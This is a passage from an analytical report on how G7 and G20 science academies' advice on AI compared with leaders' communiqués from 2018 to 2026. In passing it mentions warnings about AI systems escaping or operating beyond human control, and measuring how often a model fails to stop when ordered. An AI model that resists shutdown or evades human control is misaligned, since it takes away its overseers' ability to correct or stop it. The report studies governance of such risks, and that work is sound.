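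The Leopoldina quickly released a German working translation, *Spitzentechnologien und Datensicherheit* (2025), which is dated 12 May 2025 and marked, as usual, as unofficial. The academy's public comments were again general. Rockenbach told the press that the panel in Ottawa had discussed "ways to manage and regulate AI applications" and the responsible handling of data.

The other G20 body, the Chief Science Advisers' Roundtable, met in Pretoria on 21 September 2025, with Germany among the participants. It adopted an 18-paragraph outcome statement on research and development that does not mention AI.

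### AI as a tool in 2026

The G7 academies chose brain health, the Arctic and large satellite constellations as their topics for 2026. AI has a small part in the first. According to the Leopoldina's *Brain Health, the Arctic and Satellites* (2026), medical progress will depend on large datasets, AI, advanced imaging and genomics. The InterAcademy Partnership's *S7 academies release new statements* also lists AI among the technologies that could advance brain health while reducing inequalities. Both summaries present AI as a means of research and do not discuss its risks.

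The academies made firm demands on other subjects that year, proposing a moratorium on geoengineering in the Arctic and binding standards for removing defunct satellites from orbit. They have never asked for a moratorium on any kind of AI, unless one reads the 2024 sentence on formal safety guarantees literally.

In November 2026 the same seven academies also issued the Paris Statement, which concerns the independence of academies and academic freedom (Royal Society of Canada, *G7 Science Academies Issue Paris Statement on Academy Independence and Academic Freedom*, 2026).

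The US National Academy of Sciences, host of S20 in 2026, also chose a main subject other than AI. The G20 academies met in Washington in June to draft a statement on technology for natural hazards and disasters, and published it on 10 November, before the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December. The Royal Society of Canada's *RSC Endorses Science20 Call to Strengthen Disaster Resilience Through Technology* (2026) lists five recommendations, on data, access, local skills, human decision-making and international collaboration.

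AI is one of several technologies in this text, alongside satellites, drones and early warning systems. The fourth recommendation is the most similar to the earlier AI statements. Gibson (2026) reported in *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience* that the academies want technology to enhance human expertise without replacing it, with human oversight, continuous evaluation and accountability. For example, an AI model might forecast a flood, but an emergency manager would decide whether to evacuate a town. The academies left decisions on safety, security and data governance to national authorities rather than to intergovernmental institutions like those in the Brazilian chair's summary.

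In *Managing natural disasters through international cooperation* (2026), the Leopoldina, whose members took part in the drafting, wrote that "modern technologies" should support people in making decisions. It did not use the term AI, but the Royal Society's *G20 national science academies call for greater use of advanced technology* does.

Outside the G7 and G20 processes, academies from eight countries in the BRICS group of emerging economies endorsed the BRICS Science Academies Forum's 2026 statement, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development and Strengthening Global South Cooperation*. The eight countries include China, India and Russia.

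The National Academies have announced that the US academy will host S7 in 2027, and the Royal Society will lead S20 that year. These two academies will therefore have the first say on whether AI becomes a separate topic again.

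## What governments did with the statements

Governments have received the academies' statements every year, and G7 leaders have often written about AI since 2018, but this does not mean that the academies persuaded them. A government can accept a statement and never use it, or take up the same subject for its own reasons. Showing that the academies influenced leaders would require a citation, an official's confirmation, or an unusual idea that the academies proposed first and the leaders then adopted.

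### The handovers

On 11 April 2024 President Sergio Mattarella received the academies at the Quirinale, the presidential palace in Rome, and they gave him copies of all six of that year's statements, including the one on AI, in what the InterAcademy Partnership described as a formal presentation. The next day the documents went to Ambassador Elisabetta Belloni, who headed the prime minister's office for the G7 and G20, according to the Global Young Academy (2024), an international academy of early-career researchers that attended as a guest. This second handover was probably more important, because Italy's president has a largely ceremonial role.

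That year the G20 academies, too, gave their communiqué to government negotiators: Maurício Lyrio, Brazil's G20 sherpa, and Tatiana Rosito, who coordinated the finance ministries' side of the negotiations. ANPAD, a Brazilian association for management research, reported in *S20 Brazil 2024 releases Official Communication focused on Agenda 2030* (2024) that the recommendations "may eventually be forwarded" to the heads of state and government, so it was uncertain whether the leaders would see the text.

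In 2026 the academies had a longer conversation with a head of state, though AI was not one of that year's three topics. President Macron discussed the recommendations with the academies' rapporteurs and reaffirmed a commitment to open and free science, according to the Élysée's account in Science Japan's *Seven National Academies of Science Summit in Paris* (2026).

### Charlevoix, 2018

The academies published their digital statement on 17 May 2018. Three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Charlevoix in Quebec and made twelve commitments on AI in the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In *G7 leaders commit to STI concerns* (2018), Silva reported for Research Money that the leaders had committed to act on issues the science community had raised. Chad Gaffield, then president of the Royal Society of Canada, told Silva that the academies had "certainly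 been able to be helpful".

The two texts overlap, for example on retraining workers, privacy and safety. But the leaders credited only their own ministers, for a 2017 declaration and a statement on AI that the innovation ministers adopted in Montréal on 28 March 2018. The academies were finalising their text that month, so they and the ministers probably worked largely in parallel.

The leaders left out the academies' more demanding proposals. They promised training and labour market programmes, but not shorter hours, higher wages or a tax policy that spreads the gains. They wanted more companies to adopt AI, whereas the academies had also wanted governments to prevent monopolies. The academies had criticised "black boxed" algorithms. The leaders promised to foster transparency, but also listed "source code disclosure" among discriminatory trade practices. These positions are compatible,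 because reading a program's code rarely explains what a trained model does. Still, the leaders seem to have been more concerned than the academies about protecting companies' secrets.

In 2018, the leaders included apprenticeships among the ways to build AI skills, a year before the academies recommended them.

### Biarritz and the Global Partnership on AI, 2019 to 2020

The academies' first statement devoted to AI came out on 6 May 2019. On 26 August the G7 leaders, joined by those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, gave AI two of the eight paragraphs in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). They promised to explore ways to share "multidisciplinary research results" on AI, which resembles the academies' call to draw on many disciplines. They did not mention the academies, autonomous weapons, explainable AI or provably correct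 systems.

The leaders did cite the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets economic standards. The OECD had adopted it in May 2019, the same month as the academies' statement, so both were only weeks old when the leaders began preparing their text. They cited the one their own governments had already agreed to. This is understandable, because citing an OECD text commits a leader to nothing new, while citing the academies might reopen questions that diplomats have settled.

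At Biarritz the leaders also acknowledged the Global Partnership on AI, which brings experts and governments together to study responsible AI and began work in June 2020. The leaders attributed it to Canada and France, and the idea was older than the academies' AI statement. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had set out a shared vision of "human-centric" AI on 7 June 2018, eleven months earlier. According to Silva, the two governments called for an international study group that could become the global reference for research on AI. The academies' 2018 principles did not include such a group.

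### The Hiroshima Process, 2023

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments published eleven guiding principles for advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct for its developers. The guiding principles built on the OECD's principles. In *The G7 and AI Governance*, a paper for the Italian institute IAI, Maremonti (2024) considers them the G7's most important achievement in setting norms for AI.

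The influence of the Hiroshima documents on the G7 science academies is easier to see than the reverse, since the academies took those documents as the starting point of their 2024 statement. Maremonti reports that European Union officials told researchers at a Washington think tank that the drafting of the EU's AI Act drew on the Hiroshima Process. No official seems to have publicly said the same about the academies' advice on AI.

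### Apulia and Rio de Janeiro, 2024

The G7 leaders adopted their Apulia communiqué on 14 June 2024, nine weeks after the academies' second AI statement. In the section on AI, they promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes, common work on standards, and a framework for companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima code. They asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work. They also wrote that AI must not interfere with judges' decision-making power, one of the few firm limits in the section.

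The academies had also asked for strict standards, attention to jobs and fairer access to technology, but so had many others. The leaders used none of the academies' more distinctive ideas. The AI section contains no formal safety guarantees, no rules for open-source models and no mention of systems that escape human control.

The leaders thanked the "G7 Engagement Groups", the outside groups that advise each summit, in the communiqué's conclusion but did not name any of them. Elsewhere in the communiqué they credited an advisory body by name, welcoming the Gender Equality Advisory Council "and its recommendations".

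At their meeting in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, the G20 leaders called for safe and trustworthy AI, explainability, appropriate human oversight and further discussions on international governance, under an approach that favours innovation. They did not take up the Brazilian chair's warning about AI that could operate beyond human control.

Other groups have a better documented claim to have influenced the Rio text. *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchet, 2024), an article on Brazil's official G20 website, credits trade unions and civil society. According to Blanchet, the unions' group, L20, had discussed guidelines for the safe use of AI at work, and these were included in the declaration. Blanchet does not mention the academies, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect, because the article is about social participation and Blanchet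 is sympathetic to it.

Two months before the summit, the groups representing civil society (C20), unions (L20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) had also combined their advice on AI in the *São Luís Declaration* (2024). They asked for external audits, published risk assessments and a scientific panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. They invited other groups to join, but S20 did not sign. So many groups asked for transparency, training and international cooperation that a sentence on these subjects in a leaders' declaration cannot be traced to any one of them.

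### Kananaskis and Johannesburg, 2025

At Kananaskis in Canada, the G7 leaders made more commitments on digital technology than ever before. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counted 70, about 47 of them (just over 67 per cent) on AI. The leaders made their first AI commitments in 2018, when there were 23. Scott is the legal director of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks what leaders promise and whether they deliver.

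These figures measure how much the leaders promised, but give little evidence of where the ideas came from. The leaders and the academies also differed in emphasis. According to Scott, the leaders intended their measures to secure growth, resilience and competitiveness, with attention to inclusion and security. The G7 science academies had written a month earlier that "potentially serious risks" counterbalance the benefits of AI.

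At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, by contrast, the leaders agreed to implement recommendations on science engagement, covering open science, education and public participation, according to the G20 Research Group's *Advancing Inclusive Innovation*. These recommendations came out of meetings of the chief science advisers, government officials and research ministers, and all the members had endorsed them before the summit. The academies' statements do not go through such a process, so leaders would have to approve their content for the first time at the summit. On AI, the group found few references in the declaration to the role of science.

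### Évian, 2026

G7 leaders adopted nine documents at Évian in June 2026, according to the G7 Research Group. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers advanced AI in one paragraph. Because AI models were advancing quickly, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information.

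The leaders did not refer to the academies' earlier AI statements, but they heard directly from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies, who joined them at the summit (Euronews, 2026). In the same growth statement, the leaders acknowledged work on trade and savings imbalances by an academic experts group that the French presidency had set up. The presidency had chosen that subject and asked for the advice, which may explain why the leaders mentioned it.

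### What the InterAcademy Partnership found

The most systematic evidence comes from a November 2024 study by the InterAcademy Partnership, the first public one to compare the academies' statements with the leaders' texts across many subjects. For the study, Ben Bleasdale of the consultancy Culture Base collected 46 documents from the academies and 76 from the G7, G8 and G20 governments, all from 2013 to 2023. He analysed them by hand, identified 42 themes, and recorded whether each theme was a major subject, a minor one or absent in each year. He did not interview anyone.

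AI appears in the governments' texts every year from 2016 to 2023, and in the academies' statements every year from 2018 to 2023. Bleasdale suggests that the academies may have been responding to policymakers' interest in AI rather than creating it. His list of documents omits the Biarritz digital strategy and the Hiroshima texts of October 2023, but this does not affect the result, since he found AI in other government documents from both years.

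The study has several limits, some of which the InterAcademy Partnership states itself:

- It can show correlation but not cause.
- It counts themes, not recommendations. A promise to help companies adopt AI and a call to restrict autonomous weapons would both count as "AI".
- It compares whole years, so it cannot show who was first within 2018, for example.
- It ends in 2023, before the academies' most specific advice on AI safety.

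A network of academies commissioned the study, so its leaders' general conclusion in the preface that academies and governments are "well-aligned" warrants some caution. The findings on AI and robotics are more credible because they are less flattering to the academies. The academies raised robotics in three of the years, and the governments raised it in none. The academies' 2019 demand for formal verification of robots was part of that theme.

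The InterAcademy Partnership replies that a recommendation missing from the leaders' text may still have influenced the negotiations. This is plausible, because officials negotiate for months before a summit, and someone like Belloni could have used the academies' paper to support a point that another country then blocked. But nobody outside the negotiations can check this without interviews or minutes, and the Partnership could say the same if the officials had never opened the paper.

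### Four recommendations since 2024

Some of the academies' proposals are specific enough to trace in later government texts. For instance, if leaders had adopted formal safety guarantees, the idea would likely have come from the academies, because few other advisory groups were asking for such guarantees.

**Limits on autonomous weapons.** At Apulia the G7 leaders recognised the need for a framework for the "responsible" military use of AI. They encouraged more states to endorse two existing non-binding declarations and to comply with international humanitarian law, which the academies had also insisted on. But the leaders did not propose a ban or require a person to approve each attack. A government could follow the Apulia text and still deploy a weapon that chooses its own targets, as long as it considered the weapon lawful. The leaders' 2026 paragraph on advanced AI covers finance and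 cyber security, not weapons.

The academies may have little influence on security, since defence ministries have their own experts. The InterAcademy Partnership found that security is a common theme in leaders' texts but rare in the academies' statements, and suggested that governments may get this advice from others.

**Formal safety guarantees before deployment.** The G7 governments chose voluntary reporting. In July 2024 the OECD began a pilot in which developers described how they followed the Hiroshima code. Maremonti saw the code as a temporary step towards possibly more binding rules. The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, a date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026). They welcomed a revised version of the voluntary reporting framework and planned talks on making different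 methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

Reports of this kind can help a regulator compare models if companies use the same method to measure, for example, how often a model fails to stop when ordered to. This would support the testing and monitoring that the academies also wanted. But a voluntary framework requires no guarantee and cannot keep an unsafe model off the market.

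The academies wanted open-source models to face the same safety rules as other models, but the governments have emphasized access. At the Paris meeting, the ministers backed a "Vision on AI Openness", which Digital Watch describes as meant to clarify terms and support access to open-source and open-weight AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model has learned, but not necessarily the training data or the code. Supporting access does not rule out equal safety rules, but it does suggest that the ministers saw too little openness as the more pressing problem.

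The recommendation for shared international computing has come closest to being met, though not in the form the academies proposed. At Apulia, the G7 leaders wanted to make the benefits of AI and advanced computing available to partner countries, and they welcomed Italy's decision to set up an AI Hub for Sustainable Development with the United Nations Development Programme. The hub is meant to support local AI projects and skills through partnerships, a more modest aim than the research hubs and "CERN for AI" that the academies proposed. In 2026, the digital ministers treated computing power partly as a competition issue, alongside data, energy and talent. Competition policy can make computing cheaper for a university, but it does not provide a machine that researchers from several countries can share.

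The G7 presidency rotates every year, which makes it harder to pursue any of these proposals. Maremonti points out that the group has no permanent bodies to carry policies from one presidency to the next. The academies gave their 2024 recommendations to Italian officials, and within months Canada was preparing the following summit. The Hiroshima code lasted longer partly because the OECD took on the reporting work. No organisation supported any of the academies' four proposals in the same way.

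### The German response

Neither the German government nor the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, appears to have published a response to any of the AI statements. Germany did join in the G7 leaders' commitments on AI. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) rated it fully compliant with one of them, the Biarritz promise to explore ways of sharing research on AI. That promise was easy to keep, and Germany made it to the other G7 governments, not to the academies.

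The lack of a reply is not very surprising, since Germany has never been the host in a year with an AI statement and so was never the first government to receive one.
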